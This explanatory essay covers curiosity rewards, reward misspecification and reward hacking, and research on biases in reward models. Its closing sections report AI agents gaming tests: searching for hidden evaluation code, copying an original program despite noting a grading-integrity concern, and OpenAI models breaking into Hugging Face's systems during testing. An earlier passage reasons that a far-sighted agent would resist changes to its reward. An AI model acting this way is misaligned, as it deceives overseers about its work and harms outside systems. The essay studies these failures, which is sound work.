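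The best-known result came from two-player *Pong*, with both paddles driven by curiosity. The rallies grew longer until the Atari emulator could not handle them, and the screen started cycling through random colours. Christian calls this "de facto collaboration" between two agents in a game meant for opponents. In the paper, a single network controlled both paddles, with shared early layers and a separate output for each side, so the cooperation is less surprising than in his telling. He also says a novelty-seeking agent would find the garbage on the screen "totally delightful", but the change of colours actually crashed the policy.

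### The television

Prediction error has a serious weakness as a reward, because some things stay unpredictable however long the agent studies them. Suppose an agent predicts endless coin flips, with heads as 1 and tails as 0. Its best guess is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 on every flip. With a discount factor of 0.99, these rewards add up to 0.25/(1 − 0.99), or 25. In a new room where the error starts at 1 and halves at every step, the rewards add up to less than 2, so the agent should stay with the coin.

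Researchers usually illustrate the problem with a television showing static. Burda and colleagues tested it in a nine-room maze with a reward in the last room. An agent without curiosity never found the reward, while a curious one usually learned to reach it every time. They then added a television and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Christian says the agent was "just paralysed, just glued to the TV screen", and a video shows this. The measured effect was milder. The television drastically slowed learning, but in long runs the agents sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently.

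In the interview, Christian offers Pathak's encoder as one answer to the television problem. The encoder works for noise that the agent can't affect, such as the static over the *Doom* screen. But in the maze, where agents had the remote control, the television hindered agents with this encoder too. A change of picture shows that the agent pressed the button, so the encoder has to represent the picture.

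Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed another answer in 1991, which was to reward learning progress. The agent earns the amount by which its error has fallen. Its error on the coin is 0.25 before and after each flip, so it earns nothing there, but it earns 0.5 when its error in the new room first halves. This fits the behavior of the children with the two levers, who kept playing with a toy they could still work out. However, measuring progress in a large neural network takes a lot of computation, and Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that there was no known practical way to do it.

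Random network distillation, which Burda and Edwards published with other colleagues later in 2018, gives the agent something different to predict. One network has random weights that never change. It turns each screen into a list of numbers that mean nothing but are always the same for the same screen. A second network learns to reproduce those numbers for the screens the agent sees, and its error, which is small on familiar screens and large on new ones, is the bonus. The agent no longer gets stuck watching a coin, because the bonus doesn't depend on predicting the next flip. "Heads" and "tails" each have a fixed list of numbers, and the second network soon learns both. Static is harder to deal with because every frame is a new screen, so the bonus fades only as the second network learns how the first responds to static in general.

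The same paper reports a case of the noisy-television problem in *Montezuma's Revenge*. To stop programs from memorising a sequence of moves, the researchers made the game sometimes repeat the agent's previous action instead of the one it chose. An agent rewarded for ordinary prediction error kept moving back and forth between two rooms, because it couldn't predict whether its next step would take it across the border. It averaged 400 points, compared with 8,152 for an agent using random network distillation and 4,753 for humans.

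| Method on *Montezuma's Revenge* | Average score |
|---|---|
| DQN (2015) | 0 |
| Pseudo-count bonus, after 100 million frames (2016) | 3,439 |
| No bonus, about 2 billion frames (2018) | 2,497 |
| Prediction-error bonus, about 2 billion frames (2018) | 400 |
| Random network distillation, about 2 billion frames (2018) | 8,152 |
| Go-Explore (2019) | 43,763 |
| Go-Explore with extra knowledge of the game (2019) | 666,474 |

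Once the successful agent had collected the points it could reliably get, it would jump back and forth over a moving skull or step on and off disappearing bridges. Such risk-taking would be a bad trait outside a game. Burda and colleagues suggest that the bonus for dangerous situations stays high because they are hard to reach and so remain rare in the agent's experience.

The agent also rarely finished the first level, which has four keys and six doors. Each door uses up a key, so the agent has to save two keys for the doors at the end by leaving two easier doors shut, although opening those would earn points straight away. Oudeyer (2018), in *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, argues that curiosity helps with deceptive rewards like these because it leads a learner to ignore them. Here the bonus was too weak to have that effect.

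The highest scores came from a method with no curiosity bonus. The program in *Go-Explore* (2019) keeps a record of the places it has reached, goes back to one of them, and explores from there. Its best run scored 18 million. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the program did part of its training without the random repeats that many others faced. *First return, then explore* (2020) reports that a later version also substantially beat the human record of 1.2 million. One variant learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards, because losing a life carried no penalty. In 2020 DeepMind announced Agent57, the first program to pass its human benchmark on the whole set of 57 Atari games. The announcement says that all earlier agents had "consistently failed to score" on *Montezuma's Revenge*, but the table shows that some did score.

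Christian has since worked on intrinsic motivation as a researcher. Curiosity rewards fade as the learner improves, and he told Wiblin that this might explain why a baby enjoys moving an arm in front of its face and an adult doesn't. Christian's *Research* page lists two papers on using "adaptive intrinsic motivation" in reinforcement learning to model how learning changes across development. Their aim is to see whether curiosity rewards, which DeepMind had borrowed from psychology to improve a machine, can help explain human psychology.

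### An agent that gains nothing by faking its inputs

When Wiblin asked why curiosity might suit a more general AI, Christian answered with a safety argument. Around 2011, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring studied whether an agent called AIXI would tamper with its own reward, which researchers call wireheading. AIXI is a mathematical ideal with more computing power than any real machine could have. Christian illustrated the problem with a basketball player rewarded for the number on the scoreboard. A fairly intelligent agent learns to play basketball, but a superintelligent one learns that the number is just electrical current and rewires the board to show 9,999.

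In Christian's account, Orseau and Ring found it hard to imagine any reward other than knowledge that would avoid this kind of outcome. An agent that seeks knowledge gains nothing by faking its inputs, because doing so cuts it off from the world it is trying to learn about.

The argument depends on how the designer measures knowledge. Wiblin asked whether the agent could feed itself random images and be constantly surprised. If the reward is prediction error it could, and the agent in front of the television did something close to it. The argument needs a measure such as information gain, which is how far an observation changes the agent's beliefs:

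gain = Σ P_after(h) × log₂[P_after(h) / P_before(h)]

Here h is a hypothesis the agent considers, and Σ means summing over all of them. Suppose the agent thinks a box is equally likely to be full or empty. If it looks inside and finds the box full, it gains 1 × log₂(1/0.5), or 1 bit. If it instead covers its camera with static it knows is random, it still thinks full and empty are equally likely, so it gains 0. It also gains nothing from a picture of a full box that it knows is fake. As Bellemare and colleagues note, Orseau and others later showed that an agent should maximise its total future information gain, because maximising immediate gain doesn't lead to the best behaviour.

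Christian asked Orseau about another loophole. The agent might "bonk itself on the head", forget everything, and earn reward for learning it all again, which could be easier than working out the 20th decimal place of some constant. This reward has the same flaw as the bicycle's, because the agent gains reward for learning and loses none for forgetting. The remedy from shaping would apply here too. Treating knowledge as a potential would make the agent lose reward for whatever it forgets. Its total reward, without discounting, would then be what it knows at the end minus what it knew at the start.

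Neither repair makes the agent safe, and Christian doesn't claim that either does. The agent might dig up the Earth to see what is in the core, or take the solar system apart to build a telescope. Its reward would be very hard to fake but still not be what people want. Orseau and Ring's argument is about whether an agent keeps observing the world, and doesn't show that the agent would have any reason to avoid harming others.

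### Curiosity as a calculation

*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligent AI would not necessarily be curious. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a capable AI must investigate things it doesn't understand, but they say it can do so by calculating the value of information, without any drive to explore for its own sake. They are responding to people who hope that any superintelligent AI would be curious anyway, and would therefore value novelty and discovery as people do.

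Suppose an AI notices a discoloured patch of ground. Digging would use up 1 unit of whatever it wants, with a 2% chance of finding something worth 100. The expected benefit is 2, more than the 1 it gives up, so it digs. Curiosity often has benefits nobody could have estimated, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI can allow for this by learning from past cases that odd things are sometimes worth investigating, and setting aside some effort for them as a policy. Offering to make the AI enjoy discovery as well would be like offering a person a pill that makes them love opening car doors. People open car doors to get somewhere, and enjoying it wouldn't improve the trip.

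This is a good argument against the claim that intelligence leads to human-like curiosity. Go-Explore is a small example of a program that explores very well without a curiosity reward. The argument doesn't contradict the results with exploration bonuses, because DQN couldn't calculate what a key in an unexplored room might be worth, and a bonus is a crude substitute for that calculation.

It also doesn't refute Orseau and Ring, who claim only that an agent gains nothing by deceiving itself if its goal is knowledge. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI with a basic curiosity drive might replace it with something more efficient, which makes sense when curiosity serves some other goal. But by their own reasoning, an agent whose only goal was knowledge would refuse to give up that goal, just as their imaginary AI that wants only titanium cubes refuses to start wanting happiness.

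Their more serious objection is that an AI trained with a reward for knowledge might come to want something else, in which case Orseau and Ring's argument would no longer apply to it. They expect what an AI ends up wanting to be "only tangentially related" to what its developers trained it for.

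## How a wrong reward becomes a safety problem

The bicycle that rode in circles hurt nobody, and neither did the agent in front of the television. The case for worrying about such failures is an argument in four steps:

1. Designers can't write down exactly what they want, so they reward a proxy, meaning something that usually goes along with it.
2. A learner that maximises the proxy will find situations where the proxy and the real aim come apart.
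3. A more capable learner will find more of them.
4. So a reward that was harmless with a weak learner can become dangerous with a strong one.

Researchers call the mismatch in the first step reward misspecification. Exploiting it, as in the second, is reward hacking.

The boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, discussed elsewhere in Christian's book, is an example of both. The aim was to finish the race, but the reward was the game's score, which goes up when the boat hits targets. The agent learned to hit the same targets over and over and never finished. People play for the same score but still race, because they know what the points are for. A decade later, the game is still a common example of reward hacking and appears in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

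Christian makes the first two steps himself. He told Wiblin and Harris that every researcher has a stash of horror stories about rewards, and when Wiblin suggested that each repair exposes another problem, he agreed that it was a "game of whack-a-mole". His example of a basketball player that rewires the scoreboard only once it is superintelligent illustrates the third step. But the three chapters are mostly about how learners become capable, and readers often have to make the connection to safety themselves. Christian discusses the danger directly in the book's last part, "Normativity".

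### The creatures that liked trees

The best support for the third step in these chapters is a simulation that David Ackley and Michael Littman built in the early 1990s. Simulated creatures moved around a grid, ate, hid from predators and reproduced. Each creature inherited a mix of its parents' reward functions, with some random mutations, instead of one chosen by a programmer. It spent its life learning to get more of whatever that function rewarded. Ackley and Littman ran the simulation for seven million time steps.

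Trees gave shelter from predators, so liking trees helped creatures survive. But the creatures kept learning all their lives, and the old ones became so good at staying near trees that they never left, ran out of food and starved. Ackley called this tree senility. Evolution didn't remove it because the creatures that starved had already reproduced.

Wiblin took this to mean that the creatures lost the skills they needed elsewhere, and Christian agreed. But Christian's own account describes the opposite, that they got better at what their reward function rewarded. In the book he writes that this function was optimal for them "provided they weren't overly proficient" at maximising it. Christian himself is making the third and fourth steps of the argument here, about one small world.

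Suppose a creature earns 1 point for every step beside a tree, but must spend at least 10 steps in every 100 in the open to find enough food. A clumsy young creature strays into the open for 40 steps in 100, so it scores 60 and eats well. With practice it strays for only 20, scores 80 and still eats enough. When it strays for only 5, it scores 95 and starves. A designer wouldn't see the problem in the score, which rises throughout, or in tests on young creatures, which still eat enough.

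The simulation produced a similar result with food. Some successful creatures approached food only from certain directions, and this apparent defect protected them from a reward that was too strong. Littman says in the book that when the researchers fixed it, the creatures "ate themselves to death". In the interview, Christian says that creatures with a simple liking for food ate everything around them and later starved.

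More skill doesn't always make things worse, though. A dead creature gets no reward, so one that looked far enough ahead would go out to eat. Suppose a ten-step trip would feed it for the rest of a very long life, and it waits until the last moment to set off. Counting from then, with a discount factor of γ, it gives up (1 − γ¹⁰)/(1 − γ) of reward beside the tree by making the trip and gains γ¹⁰/(1 − γ) afterwards. The gain is larger if γ is above about 0.93, so with γ at 0.9 the creature stays where it is and dies.

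The far-sighted creature is better at looking after itself, but that doesn't make it safer for anyone else. It now has a reason to stay alive, and to stop anyone who might cut down the trees or change its reward. The argument that a wrong reward can be dangerous, and not just wasteful, depends on a motive like this and on a learner whose actions affect the real world. Christian doesn't draw this conclusion from the creatures. He told Wiblin the lesson was that designers should care about everything a learner does on the way to becoming an expert. Researchers often ignore the early mistakes, but a child who is still learning can already hurt other people.

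Christian also gave an example in which people are the environment. Social media companies used to choose notifications by predicting whether the user would respond to each one. This wore people out, and some turned notifications off. Facebook then used reinforcement learning, with the same DQN design that had learned Atari games, so that the program would account for the future responses it would lose when someone did that. "We are the Atari game in that situation," he said. Like the far-sighted creature, the new system avoids one kind of self-defeating behaviour, but it still isn't rewarded for benefiting the user.

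### Does a trained system want its reward?

In 2022, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner disputed an assumption behind the argument so far, that a learner ends up trying to maximise its reward. He argued that reward is a signal that changes the learner during training by strengthening whatever led to it. The learner need not come to want the reward itself, just as the creatures did not want to leave descendants.

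*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known example. Researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level, and it learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Running right and looking for the coin earned exactly the same reward in training, so the reward couldn't favour one over the other, and they lead to different behaviour only when somebody moves the coin.

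This weakens the second and third steps. A system that has never gained anything from a loophole has no particular reason to look for one. Christian's basketball player might have come to love playing basketball, and would then leave the scoreboard alone no matter how clever it became.

But choosing a correct reward is not enough. The coin reward was correct, and the agent still learned the wrong thing. A designer has to choose a reward that matches the aim and also make sure the learner picks up that aim, rather than something that merely went along with it in training. The choice of reward still matters because any loophole the learner stumbles on in training will earn reward, which strengthens the habit of using it. OpenAI found this in a training run for one of its internal models in 2026. Training reinforced attempts at complex cheating, such as searching for hidden files or evaluation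 code, and they became more common as the run went on. OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to try similar things in later tests.

OpenAI describes current agents that reasoned about how a test would be graded and kept working to satisfy a check that the real grader didn't make. They were pursuing a reward they had inferred from what they had read about the test. This behaviour doesn't fit the simple picture of a reward maximiser or the idea that trained systems ignore reward.

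### Learning the reward from people

Christian reports a remedy from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped prove the shaping theorem. Russell argues that people shouldn't write rewards by hand at all, because nobody can predict every loophole. Christian told Wiblin and Harris that "generally that seems right". The machine would instead learn what people want from their behavior.

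Inverse reinforcement learning is one way to do this. It works backwards from behaviour to the reward the behaviour seems to be maximising. Christian compares this to toddlers of about 18 months, who will open a cabinet door for an adult they see struggling to open it with full hands. They can tell what the adult wants years before they understand that other people have different beliefs from their own.

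A related method, inverse reward design, keeps the handwritten reward but treats it only as evidence of what the designer wants. Suppose a gardening robot earns points for quick deliveries, and its designer tested it in a garden with no flower beds, so the reward function has no penalty for crossing one. A robot that maximized this reward would drive straight across the first flower bed in its way. A robot using inverse reward design would take into account that a designer who hated crushed flowers could have written the same function for the test garden. If it assigns a 10% chance that crossing should lose 50 points, the expected loss is 5 points, so it will take a detour that loses 2. It could also stop and ask.

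People sometimes do things they don't mean to do. Christian's example is a driver who reaches for a drink and knocks the button that turns off the autopilot. A car that took this as an instruction might crash, so it should probably carry on driving. But Christian called this "a bit of a tightrope act", because a machine that is allowed to ignore what it judges to be a mistake can also overrule people when they meant what they did.

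Developers of language models mostly learn rewards in a simpler way. They show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a reward model on the choices. The reward model is itself a language model that has been adapted to produce a single number r for each answer. The usual formula for the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

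If two answers have equal scores, there is a 50% chance that a person will prefer either one. A lead of 1 point raises the chance for the higher-scoring answer to 73%, and a lead of 3 points raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The developers then use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers that score well. They don't have to write the reward by hand, but the reward model is still a proxy, and Christian has devoted some of his research since the book to how good a proxy it is.

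### Scoring every possible word

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten open-source reward models score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens are the words and word fragments that language models work with. The reward models built on Google's Gemma each scored about 256,000 tokens, and those built on Meta's Llama about 128,000. All ten did well on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

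Their answers were very different, even between two models from the same developer. The one built on Gemma gave its highest score to "LOVE" and its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence. The one built on Llama gave its highest score to "freedom" and its lowest mostly to scraps of computer code. Both also had ordinary words for minority groups among their lowest-scoring answers, and the Llama-based model ranked "homosexuals" almost last. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear disproportionately in the unsafe answers that people reject. A reward model could then learn to penalise the word instead of the abuse, much as the agent in the game learned to run right instead of finding the coin. The researchers couldn't confirm this because the developers documented their training data poorly.

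To compare the reward models with people, they used data from a website where 12,515 users had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and ideas taken from Wikipedia. They ranked the same items with each reward model and measured agreement with Kendall's τ (tau), which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average agreement between a model and the website was 0.29. Ignoring ties, the model and the website put a random pair of items in the same order about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two different reward models agreed about 78% of the time.

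Some of the disagreements were large. People ranked "Universe" first, but the models gave it an average rank of 320. Out of more than 7,000 items, "Black people" ranked about 203rd among the website's users and 6,591st among the models. Five of the models put "Unconditional love" first, but one put "Sports bra" first and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. People ranked "The Holocaust" last, and most of the models ranked it substantially higher.

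The website is not a reliable measure of human values, because its users aren't a representative sample, they saw pictures, and they were asked "Which do you rank higher?", which isn't quite the question the models had to answer. The disagreements among the ten reward models are harder to dismiss, since all of them were supposed to represent human preferences and were given the same question. A developer who picks a model from the top of the leaderboard is also picking a set of values, probably without knowing it.

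Christian and colleagues then searched for longer answers with high scores, using a method that hackers and researchers developed to get language models to break their rules. The method starts with a string of tokens and repeatedly swaps them for others that raise the score. For "What is the best thing ever?" it found an answer ending "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!", which scored 9.68. For the question about the worst thing ever, one of the highest-scoring answers began "PHD HERE" and ended "This famous response WINS!" Boasting raised the score even though no one had written a rule to reward it.

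This is good evidence for the second step of the argument, since a learned reward has loopholes too. It is weaker evidence about what happens in practice, because nobody trained a language model on these reward models. Developers also normally penalise a language model for drifting too far from its original way of writing, which makes nonsense like this less likely.

The same research suggested that some of the odd preferences carried over from the original language model to the reward model. Common words tended to get higher scores than rare ones, although being common doesn't make a word a better answer. After Christian and colleagues adjusted for pleasant words being more common, the effect was clear in eight of the ten models for "the worst thing ever", five for "the greatest" and only two for "the best".

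### Love, freedom and the base model

A developer builds a reward model from a base model, a language model that has already learned to predict enormous amounts of text in a stage called pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the choice of base model explains the split between love and freedom.

They used word lists from psychology for two broad kinds of value. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern achieving individual goals. Communion words, such as "friends" and "relationships", concern ties to other people. They gave the same ten reward models 54 versions of the question, half about the greatest thing and half about the worst. For the greatest thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For the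 worst thing, the pattern reversed. The difference was medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations). Both groups had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, with averages of five and zero for Gemma and 3.67 and 2.33 for Llama.

The ten models from the internet differ in more than their base models, so this result alone doesn't establish the cause. Christian and colleagues then found the same split in the base models, in the probabilities they gave to agency and communion words before any training on human preferences.

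They also measured the difference between the two families directly. If p is the probability that Gemma gives an answer and q the probability that Llama gives it, then log q − log p acts as a hidden reward: it is what someone would have to reward to turn Gemma into Llama. The trouble is that this number can be huge for junk that neither would ever write. If q is one in a billion and p one in a trillion, the difference is 6.9. For an answer with q at 60% and p at 5%, it is only 2.5. So they multiplied it by the average of the two probabilities:

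score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

The second answer now scores about 0.8, and the junk scores almost nothing. On this measure, Llama's top answer out of more than 85,000 tokens was "Freedom", and Gemma's, ignoring a formatting symbol, was "Love". "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model, and the gap generally grew with model size.

The most informative experiment was to train new reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, with the same data and settings. With 77,000 human comparisons, the gap between them narrowed until about a third of the way through training, then levelled off and never closed. Overcoming it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. That much data was not enough for reward models built on Qwen, a Chinese model family, which leaned towards communion even more than Gemma did. Another developer's pair of reward models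 still had a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, though their training method deliberately preserved some of the base model's abilities and may have preserved its leanings too.

So the bias is stubborn but not permanent, at least for one pair of base models and two kinds of value. It matters more than its size suggests because the base model affects the final product twice. In the standard theory, reinforcement learning changes the probability of each answer like this:

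new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

where β (beta) sets how strongly the reward counts. Suppose a base model is twice as likely to answer "love" as "freedom", and a reward model built on it scores "love" 1 point higher. With β at 1, the trained model will be 2 × 2.72, or 5.4, times as likely to answer "love". The first factor comes from the base model openly, and the second looks like human preference but may be partly the base model again.

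Neither "love" nor "freedom" is a dangerous answer, but the finding matters for Russell's remedy because some of what a learned reward favours did not come from anyone's expressed preferences. It doesn't refute Russell, because standard reward models carry out only half of his idea. They learn from people, but the language model is then trained to maximise their single-number score as if it were exactly what people want. The robot at the flower bed was careful because it remained unsure what its designer wanted, and standard reward models leave out that uncertainty.

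### Reward hacking in 2026

OpenAI reports that most of the reward hacks it sees are still simple, such as finding the answers on a public website, but that the hacks have become more complex as its models have become more capable. This is the third step of the argument, observed in systems far more advanced than Ackley and Littman's creatures. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while they were being tested. OpenAI says a main cause was that the models were trying to cheat on the test. Christian has since written a paper titled *An unexamined cause of the OpenAI Hugging Face hacking incident: Its binary performance metric*.

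Another of OpenAI's examples suggests that a machine may misbehave even if it understands what people want. An agent tasked with recreating a piece of software got hold of the original. In its written reasoning, it asked whether copying the original might be a "grading integrity issue", then decided to go ahead. It copied it into its answer and received a high reward. Unlike the bicycle agent, which had no idea that anyone wanted it to arrive, this agent had at least some idea that its solution might not be what the designers wanted. Inverse reward design would help a machine that is unsure what its designers want, but the machine must also have learned to care about what they want.
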